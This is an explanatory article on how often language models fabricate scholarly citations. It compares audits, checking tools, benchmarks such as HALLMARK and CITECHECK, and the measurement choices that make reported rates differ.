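# Fabricated citations from language models: measured rates across disciplines and model generations

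## What a fabricated citation is and how it arises

A fabricated citation is a reference to a book, article or other work that does not exist. Such references occasionally reached print before anyone used artificial intelligence to write, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often produce them when a user asks for sources. They tend to look right because they name researchers who work in the field, a journal that covers the subject and a volume number that fits the year. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) lists examples from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, US government reports that later needed corrections, and a consultancy's work that ended in a refund of 98,000 Australian dollars.

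Researchers have been measuring the problem since 2023, and their figures vary widely. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put the same requests to 13 models in *GHOSTCITE*, and between 14% and 95% of the references failed their check, depending on the model. The spread across the literature comes partly from differences between models and partly from disagreement about what to count.

### How a model produces a reference

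A reference lists a work's authors, title, venue (a journal, conference or publisher) and year. It usually also includes a volume and page range and, for most recent articles, a DOI (digital object identifier). A publisher registers this string for the work, and a public resolver turns it into a link.

A language model writes text in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Its developers train it on huge quantities of text, including reference lists, which leaves it with statistical patterns rather than a catalogue of works. Without a search tool, the model builds a reference from those patterns and looks nothing up. After "Annual Review of Clinical Psychology" and "2022", the number 18 is a likely continuation because the journal published volume 18 that year. The model can therefore give the correct volume number even when the article it cites does not exist.

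Language models get some parts of a citation wrong more often than others. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 pointed to real papers but had details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the 68, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that blogs and teaching materials mention a paper by its title and first author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. The accuracy of the year had no relation to how often the paper was cited, and Niimi suggests that the model fills in a year when there was a lot of research on the topic.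 This explanation is sensible but remains a guess, because it rests on the lack of a correlation in 68 records.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) examined a larger sample of 108,000 references from nine fairly small open models. Author lists were by far the least accurate part. When asked for 15 references at a time, the models got only 3% to 13% of author lists right, compared with 11% to 40% of titles. The apparent conflict with Niimi may arise because Niimi scored the first author separately from the others, and a long list of names leaves more room for error. Changing the citation style, for instance from APA to Vancouver, made no measurable difference.

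Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of one of the models, whether a given part of a reference was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part they were trained for and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other parts. The classifiers did not detect a general signal that a whole reference is fabricated, if one exists. A model can therefore get the title right and the authors wrong, or the reverse, in the same reference.

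### Four kinds of failure

Some references describe a work that does not exist and does not resemble any particular real one. Ansari's clearest example comes from a NeurIPS paper that cites "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatar-based interaction in virtual environments, with a false volume number, page numbers and DOI.

More often, a fabricated citation combines parts of real ones. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis and received a reference to an article by "Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora". Some of the author names came from one genuine study, the opening of the title from another and the journal from a third. A composite reference like this is still fabricated, because the work it describes does not exist. The border between composites and outright inventions is blurred, since even the Smith and Doe reference named a real journal.

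Estimates of the mix differ widely. Ansari classed 66 of 100 false references in NeurIPS papers as total fabrications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classed only 6.0% of the references that failed verification as outright fabrications, and 58.3% as probably real papers that had narrowly missed the matching threshold. Differences in method explain much of this gap. Ansari, working alone, sorted references that the detection company GPTZero had already flagged as false. The other audit sorted references by text similarity to the nearest database record, and a made-up title full of stock phrases will usually resemble some real title.

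A metadata error differs from a fabricated citation in that the cited work exists, but the reference gives the wrong author, year, journal, pages or DOI. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) includes a mild case in which Google's Gemini described a well-known 2012 conference paper correctly but gave page numbers that were nine pages off. In a more serious case, OpenAI's GPT-5 returned the record of another real paper by the same first author, from the same year and on the same kind of cancer. The record's volume and page numbers matched its journal, and someone checking only that the cited work exists would have missed the error.

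Finally, a reference can be completely accurate and still not support the sentence that cites it. Chelli and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, found a related problem when they asked chatbots for randomised trials of shoulder treatments. Only 39% of the real papers from GPT-3.5 and 49% of those from GPT-4 were randomised studies. Finding such mismatches requires reading the cited work, so most audits of fabrication leave them out, and a low fabrication rate is no evidence that they are rare.

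The fabrication rate is the share of checked references that are inventions or composites. The error rate also counts references with metadata errors, and many papers call this larger figure the hallucination rate.

### Cases near the boundary

To tell a composite from a badly garbled real reference, researchers need a rule for when a reference counts as real. Linardon and colleagues (2025) used a reasonable one in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They accepted a reference as genuine if they could find a real publication that closely matched both its title and its authors, even if other details were wrong.

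In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference that looks convincing but fails this test. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 review, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, the co-authors have published with Schleider, and some of the title's words appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume fits the year, and the page numbers are plausible for that volume. The DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but does not resolve. Several real papers resemble this review, but none matches it, so the reference is a composite.

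Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, found a case that is harder to classify. Google Scholar notified him that *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026) had cited his work, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but it gave the journal as Nature, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A reader who searched only Nature's archives would have concluded that the work did not exist. Cabanac suspected a hallucination, and Duane told Nature that the reference was a corrupted version of one a language model had suggested. In March 2026 the dental journal corrected the paper to cite the preprint. Because the reference corresponded to an identifiable work, it was a severe metadata error rather than a fabricated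 citation.

A false title can arise without a language model. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at three AI conferences that cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real 2020 paper is titled "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". They traced the likely origin to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews, where the cite button returned the wrong title. Authors presumably copied it from there or from one another.

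The hardest references to classify are those to works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. A 2024 security paper cites "Zhao et al." on detecting malicious hardware with thermal maps. Google Scholar has citation records for the work, all from a consistent group of researchers, but Xu and colleagues could find no copy of it, no database entry and no trace in the journal's archive. They suspect it is an internal or restricted document but still count it as a "ghost citation". "Unmatched reference" is a safer term, because the failure to find a record could mean fabrication, a parsing fault or a work that no database has indexed.

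Ansari describes a false reference in a NeurIPS paper, to a depth-estimation method called "Neuralrgb-d", that also appeared in the first version of a preprint by other authors. Ansari thinks a model learned the reference from the preprint during training and reproduced it. The NeurIPS authors could just as easily have copied it from the preprint themselves, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

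### What auditors count

An auditor with hundreds of references to get through needs a rule, and the rules in use cut across these distinctions in different places.

Xu and colleagues check only the title, and a reference passes if the closest title they can find is more than 90% similar, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. Dolan (2024) reports in *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate* that Jordan MacDonald, a psychology doctoral student in Canada, marked a reference as hallucinated if its DOI did not lead to a real document. Chelli and colleagues call a paper hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year are wrong. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of neurocritical care, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) graded each reference from 0 to 3, where 0 is fully accurate,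 1 has a minor slip such as a typo, 2 has a wrong title, author, journal or year, and 3 is a complete fabrication.

In Niimi's experiment, GPT-4.1 cited "Switch Transformers: Scaling to Trillion Parameter Models with Simple and Efficient Sparsity" as a 2023 conference paper by Shazeer and four others. A paper with exactly that title exists, but its authors are Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, in that order, and it was published in a journal in 2022. The table applies the four rules to this reference and, for comparison, to the AugMix one.

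| Rule | Switch Transformers (right title, wrong first author and year) | AugMix (wrong title, right first author and year) |
|---|---|---|
| Title not found | Passes | Fails |
| DOI does not resolve | No DOI to test | No DOI to test |
| Two of title, first author and year wrong | Fails | Passes |
| Score from 0 to 3 | 2, inaccurate but not fabricated | 2, inaccurate but not fabricated |

Both references are to real works, but each would be classed as fabricated under one of the two rules, the title rule or the two-out-of-three rule, and as real under the other. Xu and colleagues limit such errors when checking published papers by searching by hand for every reference their software flags, which is how they recognised AugMix as a metadata error.

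If GPT-4.1 had attached a DOI, the verdict under MacDonald's rule would have depended only on where the DOI led. This is the weakest of the four rules because it can pass fabricated references and reject real ones. Linardon and colleagues tested 33 DOIs on fabricated references, and 21 of them opened real, unrelated articles; a checker who only clicks the link would pass all 21. Chelli and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the correct DOI for only 17 of the 84 real papers it cited with one. MacDonald did inspect a random selection more closely, and noticed working DOIs attached to the wrong articles.

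Other audits use broader or narrower definitions. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking tools, counts a reference as hallucinated if it has a wrong venue, an invalid identifier, or a wrong year that isn't explained by the gap between preprint and final version. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, counts a reference only if repeated manual searches find no such publication and some of the bibliographic information is verifiably made up. Ansari's set of 100 "fabricated" citations includes a real paper on testing multistep reasoning, cited with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. *Testing Our Foundations* would not have counted this citation, because the paper exists.

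The choice of cutoff score can nearly double the rate reported for the same references. Seifi and Seyfi checked 300 references from three models and found that 55.0% scored 1 or more and 28.3% scored 3. Their abstract calls the larger figure "hallucination" and the smaller one "fabrication". A reader who compares the 55.0% with another study's fabrication rate will think the models were much worse than they were.

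### Errors older than language models

Wrong references were common long before chatbots. Naddaf and Quill list the usual errors: misspelled names, wrong years, wrong journal titles and faulty DOIs. References to works that never existed also predate chatbots. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) investigates one that the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed in 2017 in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. Elsevier had made up the entry, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton (2000), to illustrate its reference format. According to Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017), the journal named in the entry did not exist either, yet Web of Science showed almost 400 citations to the article. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, blames sloppy writing and quality control, and possibly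 a software fault that left the sample entry in manuscripts.

Xu and colleagues give a less famous example from a 2022 security conference, held a few months before ChatGPT's release. A paper there cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of another conference's 2021 proceedings, but Xu and colleagues checked those proceedings and did not find it. A published reference to a work that can't be found therefore doesn't prove that a model wrote the reference, and any count of such references includes some that people produced unaided.

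### Asking models and checking papers

Audits use one of two designs. In an elicitation audit, researchers ask a model for references and check the ones it gives, as in the studies by Niimi, Chelli, Linardon and Seifi. In a corpus audit, they check the reference lists of papers that people have written, submitted or published. Both designs produce percentages, but these measure different things.

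Xu and colleagues used the same software to check references elicited from models and references in published papers. About 332,000 references were elicited, and 50.3% of them failed the title check. In the published papers, they confirmed 739 of 2.2 million references as invalid, roughly one in 3,000. Hand-checking explains a small part of the gap, since they reviewed every flagged reference in the published papers but only samples of the elicited ones.

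The rate also depends on whether a study counts papers or references. Those 739 references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers in the corpus, but made up only 0.03% of its references, because the average paper cites 39 works. Corpus audits usually report the share of papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter to The Lancet that reported such a share, one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026. That figure cannot be compared with the 28.3% of references that Seifi and Seyfi found.

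Even with the same unit, the two rates would measure different things. The number of fabricated references that reach print depends on how many references authors take from a model, what share of those are fabricated, and what share of the fabrications get past authors, reviewers and editors. Suppose that one reference in 100 comes from a model, that a fifth of those are fabricated, and that half of the fabrications survive checking. The published rate is then one in 1,000, while the elicited rate is one in five. A corpus audit measures only the product of the three factors, so its figure can rise because more authors use models, even while the models fabricate less often.

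## How auditors decide whether a cited work exists

A failed search cannot prove that a work does not exist, so the result of an audit depends on where the auditor searches and how closely a record must match the citation to count. CiteVerifier, the program Xu and colleagues used for both of their audits, takes a fairly typical approach.

### From a reference to a verdict

A NeurIPS paper from 2025 cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the Journal of Software Engineering. To check a reference like this, CiteVerifier first uses the program GROBID to split it into authors, title, venue and year. It then searches for the title in its own earlier results, a copy of the computer science bibliography DBLP, Google Scholar and finally the open web, stopping at the first good match. If it finds none, a language model parses the raw text again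 in case GROBID split the title incorrectly, and the search starts over.

CiteVerifier compares titles by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into the other. It divides that number by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. A title passes if it scores above 0.9, so an 80-character title can differ by seven characters, but a 30-character title can differ by only two. Xu and colleagues chose this threshold because only 0.4% of references to real papers scored 0.9 or lower. The scores of model-generated references rise gradually, with no obvious gap in which to place the threshold, so a different choice would have produced a different fabrication rate.

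For the published papers, sixteen research assistants checked each of the 2,530 flagged references by hand at least twice, which took about a month. They found no trace of the watermarking article. Another flagged reference, "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", was a heavily shortened version of a real paper's title, so it counted as a metadata error.

Each stage can go wrong, and parsing errors can do the most damage. The first version of İlter's preprint *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved. İlter then repeated the audit using the papers' LaTeX source files, which separate references cleanly, instead of text extracted from PDFs. None of the 939 "phantoms" in the first version was fabricated. One cause of the error was a search pattern for DOIs that also captured the text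 after them, which made valid identifiers invalid. The original program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), nine of them in those 16 papers.

The choice of database also affects whether an auditor finds a work. According to *CheckIfExist* (2026), which presents a free checking tool, Crossref is excellent for works with a registered DOI but can miss preprints, regional journals and older publications. Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine, while OpenAlex has the widest coverage but less consistent records. An auditor who uses several databases must decide what to do when they disagree.

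Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for reference checkers, looked up the same references in Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv. When they flagged a reference if any one of the three had no matching title, they flagged 83.5% of the faulty references but also 72.9% of the correct ones. When they flagged it only if all three had no matching title, they flagged just 4.9% of the correct references but only 25.1% of the faulty ones, largely because many of the benchmark's faulty entries have a real title and a wrong author or venue. Semantic Scholar also refused their requests, and a checker that treats a failed request as "no record found" can wrongly flag a real work.

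Some auditors do not score every reference. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of how well AI can trace magnetic order through the scientific literature, leaves 41 of 589 citations unscored because the nearest title was too similar to rule out a match but too different to confirm one. It also does not count a dead DOI as evidence of fabrication. These choices make the measured rate more trustworthy, but it then covers only the references that were easier to judge.

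### Why precision falls when fabrication is rare

Xu and colleagues checked samples of CiteVerifier's verdicts on model-generated references by hand. Of 400 references it had rejected, 392 were invalid. Of the other eight, four pointed to things other than papers, three were poorly indexed and one was from outside computer science. The software was much less accurate on published papers, where only 739 (29%) of the 2,530 references it flagged were invalid. People found that 1,301 of the rest were valid and 490 were websites, code repositories and similar sources.

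The software had not become careless. Precision, the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, depends on how common fabrication is in the material. Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 5,000 of 10,000 references are fabricated, it flags 4,750 of those and 50 real ones, for a precision of 99%. If only 10 of the 10,000 are fabricated, it catches nine or ten of them and still flags about 100 real ones, and precision drops below 10%. In general, where *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of real references that it wrongly flags:

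precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The share of CiteVerifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many references are invalid. In the published papers, it wrongly flagged 1,791 of 2.2 million references, or about one in 1,200. The hand-checked sample suggests it did much worse on model-generated references, wrongly flagging about one real reference in 50. Yet 98% of its flags there were correct, because half of all the references were invalid, compared with one in 3,000 in the published papers. The comparison is rough, since it rests on eight errors in a sample of 400, and Xu and colleagues had filtered out text-extraction errors before reviewing the published references.

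Software alone is therefore often enough for an elicitation audit, but in a corpus audit most of the references it flags may be false alarms. Auditors cannot check millions of references by hand, but they can check the flagged ones, though the work is tedious. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an alternative that Zhao and colleagues used for 111 million references. They counted only the increase in unmatched references over the level before chatbots.

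Because fabrications are rare, it is also hard to know how many the software missed. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 published references that the software had passed, found no invalid ones and took this as a sign of accuracy. But finding no failures in a sample of 400 is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%. In a corpus of 2.2 million references, that would be more than 16,000 invalid ones, over 20 times as many as the study found. The true number is probably much lower, but the sample is too small to establish that.

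Auditors are most likely to miss fabricated citations that mix real and invented details under a real or nearly real title. Of the 13 fabrications İlter found, nine combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those nine also had the real work's correct arXiv identifier. Even an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

### How the cut-off changes the rate

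Some checkers score several parts of a reference together, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* shows how much then depends on the cut-off. Its author, the engineer M.Z. Naser, collected 69,557 references from ten models and compared each one with records in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The comparison yields a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

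Title similarity here is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference that scores 80 or more counts as confirmed, and one that scores from 65 to 79 counts as a "probable" match. The main results count all references scoring below 80 as hallucinated, including the probable matches.

A reference with the false AugMix title, which CiteVerifier rejects, can pass under Naser's formula. The false and real titles share 10 of 13 different words, for a title similarity of 0.77. By edit distance they are only about 0.57 similar, because two phrases appear in one title but not the other. With the right authors and year, the reference scores 86 and passes comfortably.

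Under these weights, a citation with the exact title and the right year scores 80 even if every author is wrong, so a real article credited to invented authors counts as confirmed. But a citation with the exact title, the wrong year and half the marks for authors scores 70, so a real paper cited with a few wrong details counts as hallucinated.

The second problem is far more common in practice. At a cut-off of 80, 41.7% of references count as hallucinated. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces this to 17.4%, because 16,939 references fall between the two cut-offs. It also changes the ranking of the models, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano dropping from second to fifth and Meta's Llama 4 Scout rising from ninth to sixth.

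Naser tested the pipeline on 225 references, 75 from each group. All the confirmed references were real, as were 71 in the disputed band and 8 below it. If these proportions hold for the whole set, about 900 references in the band and 10,800 below it are not real. The overall rate is then around 17%, almost the same as the rate at the lower cut-off, because the unreal references in the band nearly offset the real ones below it.

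The stricter rates therefore greatly overestimate fabrication. Naser calls them "conservative estimates" in one place and "conservative upper bounds" in another, but only the second description fits the results. The corrected figure also has a weakness, because another language model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, did the validation instead of people.

### Checks that need no database

A model's own answers can sometimes reveal that a reference is fabricated. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked each of six models for 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They labelled a title as real if a Bing search for its exact wording returned any results. Four experts each agreed with this crude test on 99 or 100 of 100 titles.

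The researchers then questioned the models about the titles in two ways. The direct method was to ask ten times whether the work existed and count the yes answers. The indirect method was to ask in three separate sessions who had written it and compare the answers. A model usually named the same authors each time for a real paper it had learned about, but tended to name different ones for an invented paper.

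For GPT-4, the indirect method reached an AUC of 0.878 and the best direct question 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen real reference better than a randomly chosen fabricated one. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method helped much with the smaller Llama models. The indirect method failed when an invented title strongly suggested particular authors. For example, GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it to Hillier and Lieberman all three times, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods only partially reliable and impractically expensive.

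A simpler method is to repeat the original request and see which references recur. When Naser ran each prompt three times, 28.6% of the references a model gave only once matched a database record, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Xu and colleagues also found that valid references recurred across runs more often than invalid ones. One would expect this if a model has learned a real reference from many documents but makes up a fabricated one anew each time.

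Agreement between models is a similar sign that a work exists. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles that came from a single model matched a record, against 87.4% of those from two models. The paper gives two figures for three models, 95.6% and 91.8%. The first probably covers titles from three or more models and the second titles from exactly three, since the paper also lists 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more.

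These filters are easy to run, but they discard any real work that only one model cites, which affects obscure papers most. Agreement is also weaker evidence that a work exists when the models are closely related, because two models trained on similar data could plausibly repeat the same mistake. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared between 15% and 25%.

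Naser also trained a classifier to spot false references from their text alone, using 27 features such as the number of authors and the length of the title. Its AUC was 0.876. On references from models not included in its training data, the AUC averaged 0.834, but it was only 0.672 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The references labelled as hallucinated had slightly fewer authors on average, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

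The labels make these results hard to interpret. The classifier was trained on labels set by the cut-off of 80, and most of the training references labelled hallucinated come from the disputed band, where nearly all the validated examples were real. It may therefore be detecting carelessly written references as much as invented ones. The percentages for repetition and agreement depend on the same cut-off.

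### Language models as judges

Xu and colleagues tested whether chatbots can tell if a reference is real. They had 13 models, with online search switched on, judge 100 references from published papers, half valid and half invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, with 56%, and it did so by calling 94 of the 100 references invalid.

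This was a hard test because the invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers. Xu and colleagues also used the models through a third-party service, and they note that its search setting may not have enabled the vendors' full search tools. The result is a good reason not to trust a casual check by a chatbot, but it does not show how well a carefully designed checker can perform.

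A test of a citation checker needs real references as well as fabricated ones, to show how often the checker wrongly flags real work. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tests a checking tool on 100 known fabrications from NeurIPS papers and acknowledges that such a set cannot measure precision, because it contains no real references. On mixed sets, false alarms are often the main problem. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 caught many of the forgeries in the CiteAudit benchmark but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 correct references but missed 15 of the faulty ones.

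HALLMARK is the most detailed of these tests. Kim and colleagues assembled 2,526 references, 1,036 of them correct records of machine learning papers and preprints. The rest contain 14 kinds of fault, from invented DOIs and swapped authors to papers that don't exist. The researchers made most of the faulty entries by altering real records or having a language model write false ones, and only 108 come from published papers.

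The table gives results for the 1,119 references in the benchmark's main public set. The last two columns apply the precision formula to the detection rates. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of faulty references in conference submissions, and Xu and colleagues give a figure of one in 3,000 for published papers.

| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Correct references flagged | False alarms per catch if 2% are faulty | False alarms per catch if 1 in 3,000 is faulty |
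|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 5 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 8 | 510 |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 24 | 1,500 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 24 | 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 38 | 2,300 |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 3 | 190 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 2 | 110 |

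DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 catch about the same share of faults, but a conference using DeepSeek-V3.2 would have to clear more than four times as many false alarms. The last column probably overstates the burden for a conference that wants to catch every wrong author or year, because such errors are far more common than one in 3,000.

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more faults, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing. The better results in the last two rows come from bibtex-updater, a rule-based program by Kim and colleagues that looks for a contradiction between the reference and a record. In the combined version, the program settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones, about a fifth of the total, to a language model that can search. Because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, they treat its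 scores as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking.

Models that answer from memory also do poorly on recent papers. On a separate set with papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of the correct references, up from 41.1%, because it treated unfamiliar work as fake. The newest Claude models in the test did no worse on this set, though they may have seen the papers in training.

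Search looks more effective in another benchmark. For *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) took 982 real physics references, left 356 unchanged, introduced small errors into 300 and turned 326 into fabrications. Their system first looks for the closest real publication in scholarly databases and, if necessary, on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the reference with that record and scores the match from 0 to 10. The system labels a reference fabricated if it scores below 1.25 and correct if it scores 7.25 or more. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second model call reviews the verdict.

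The system correctly sorted 88.9% of the 792 references held back for testing into the three classes. The best ordinary chatbot set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and some worked examples, classified 83.2% correctly. Without the examples, it got 81.6% right with search and 70.1% from memory. Search also helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the false alarms in HALLMARK seem to come from how a checker uses its lookups rather than from searching itself.

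CITECHECK distinguished fabricated references from the other classes almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100 (F1 combines precision with the share of cases caught). It scored 81.7 for references with small errors. The first score probably overstates its ability, because Khajavi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the fabrications and told it to put at least one made-up name in each title. One fabrication credits "Farnsworth & Qanzar" with a paper on the "HelioTrace Method". A fabrication that combined real authors with an ordinary title would be harder to catch. Also, a third of the references in the test were fabricated, a far higher share than any checker would meet in published papers.

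## Why audits of the same model report different rates

DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both of the largest elicitation audits of 2026. Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of DeepSeek's references and 45.8% of Llama's failed the check, while Naser found rates of 28.9% and 33.5%. DeepSeek's rate is twice as high in Naser's audit, but Llama's is about a quarter lower, whereas a stricter check would have raised both. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked the models to do and which answers they averaged.

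### What the two audits asked for

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models in 40 areas of computer science. In each request, they gave the model an area, such as robotics, and an example paper, and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references. They required the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and ruled out explanations, apologies and empty lists. They requested 28,800 references from each model, half of them with a search setting switched on, and extracted 331,809 across all the models.

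| Model | Developer | Well-formed answers | References | Failed title check | Failed with search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 97.7% | 27,973 | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 97.2% | 27,835 | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 100% | 28,800 | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 99.4% | 28,546 | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 89.1% | 24,955 | 41.9% | 42.3% |
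| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 97.3% | 27,925 | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 97.9% | 28,366 | 50.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95.8% | 27,102 | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu | 95.1% | 27,332 | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | ByteDance | 48.8% | 11,090 | 78.6% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 99.0% | 28,627 | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 93.4% | 27,164 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
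| Hunyuan A13B | Tencent | 62.9% | 16,094 | 94.9% | 95.3% |

Naser tested ten models, leaving out the largest ones, on 101 narrower topics such as "buckling restrained braces in seismic design". The topics came from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. For each topic, Naser asked three times for the most important papers and three times for recent advances. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers, but only ones they were confident existed. In a separate task, the models chose five papers from a list of candidates. The total of 69,557 references covers both tasks.

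| Model | Developer | References | Scored below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 8,471 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 8,105 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 7,824 | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral | 7,976 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 7,745 | 48.8% |
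| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 8,952 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 6,834 | 56.8% |

### Why the shared models moved in opposite directions

Naser's rates include papers that models chose from lists, which makes them much lower than they would be for references from memory alone. When models answered from memory, 55.0% of their references to important older papers failed, as did 74.1% of those to recent ones. The overall rate was 41.7%, so the papers chosen from lists must have failed much less often.

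Models rarely invent a reference when given a list of papers to cite from. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested models this way. For every model, on average at most 1.2% of the citations in an answer matched none of the listed papers. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the highest rate in Naser's table, was 0.36%.

Naser does not report how many references came from each task. The response counts imply about 606 list answers per model, or 3,030 papers at five per answer. If all of those papers passed the match, DeepSeek's 2,448 failures came from its other 5,441 references, a rate of 45%. The same calculation gives 53% for Llama. Both rates would then be higher than those Xu and colleagues found, so the two models' rates would no longer differ from theirs in opposite directions. These rates are upper limits, because some papers chosen from lists may have failed the match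 or gone uncounted. At least one of these must have happened with GPT-5-nano, because its 767 failures exceed the 263 references left after subtracting 3,030.

A third audit also includes both models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. They called an answer verifiable if its title matched a real paper and its DOI or PubMed number led to that paper. DeepSeek again did better, with 45.4% of its answers verifiable against Llama's 36.5%. These figures cannot be converted into fabrication rates, because a real paper with a wrong identifier also fails. All three audits rank DeepSeek ahead, but Llama overtakes it at Naser's lower cut-off, which makes the order less certain.

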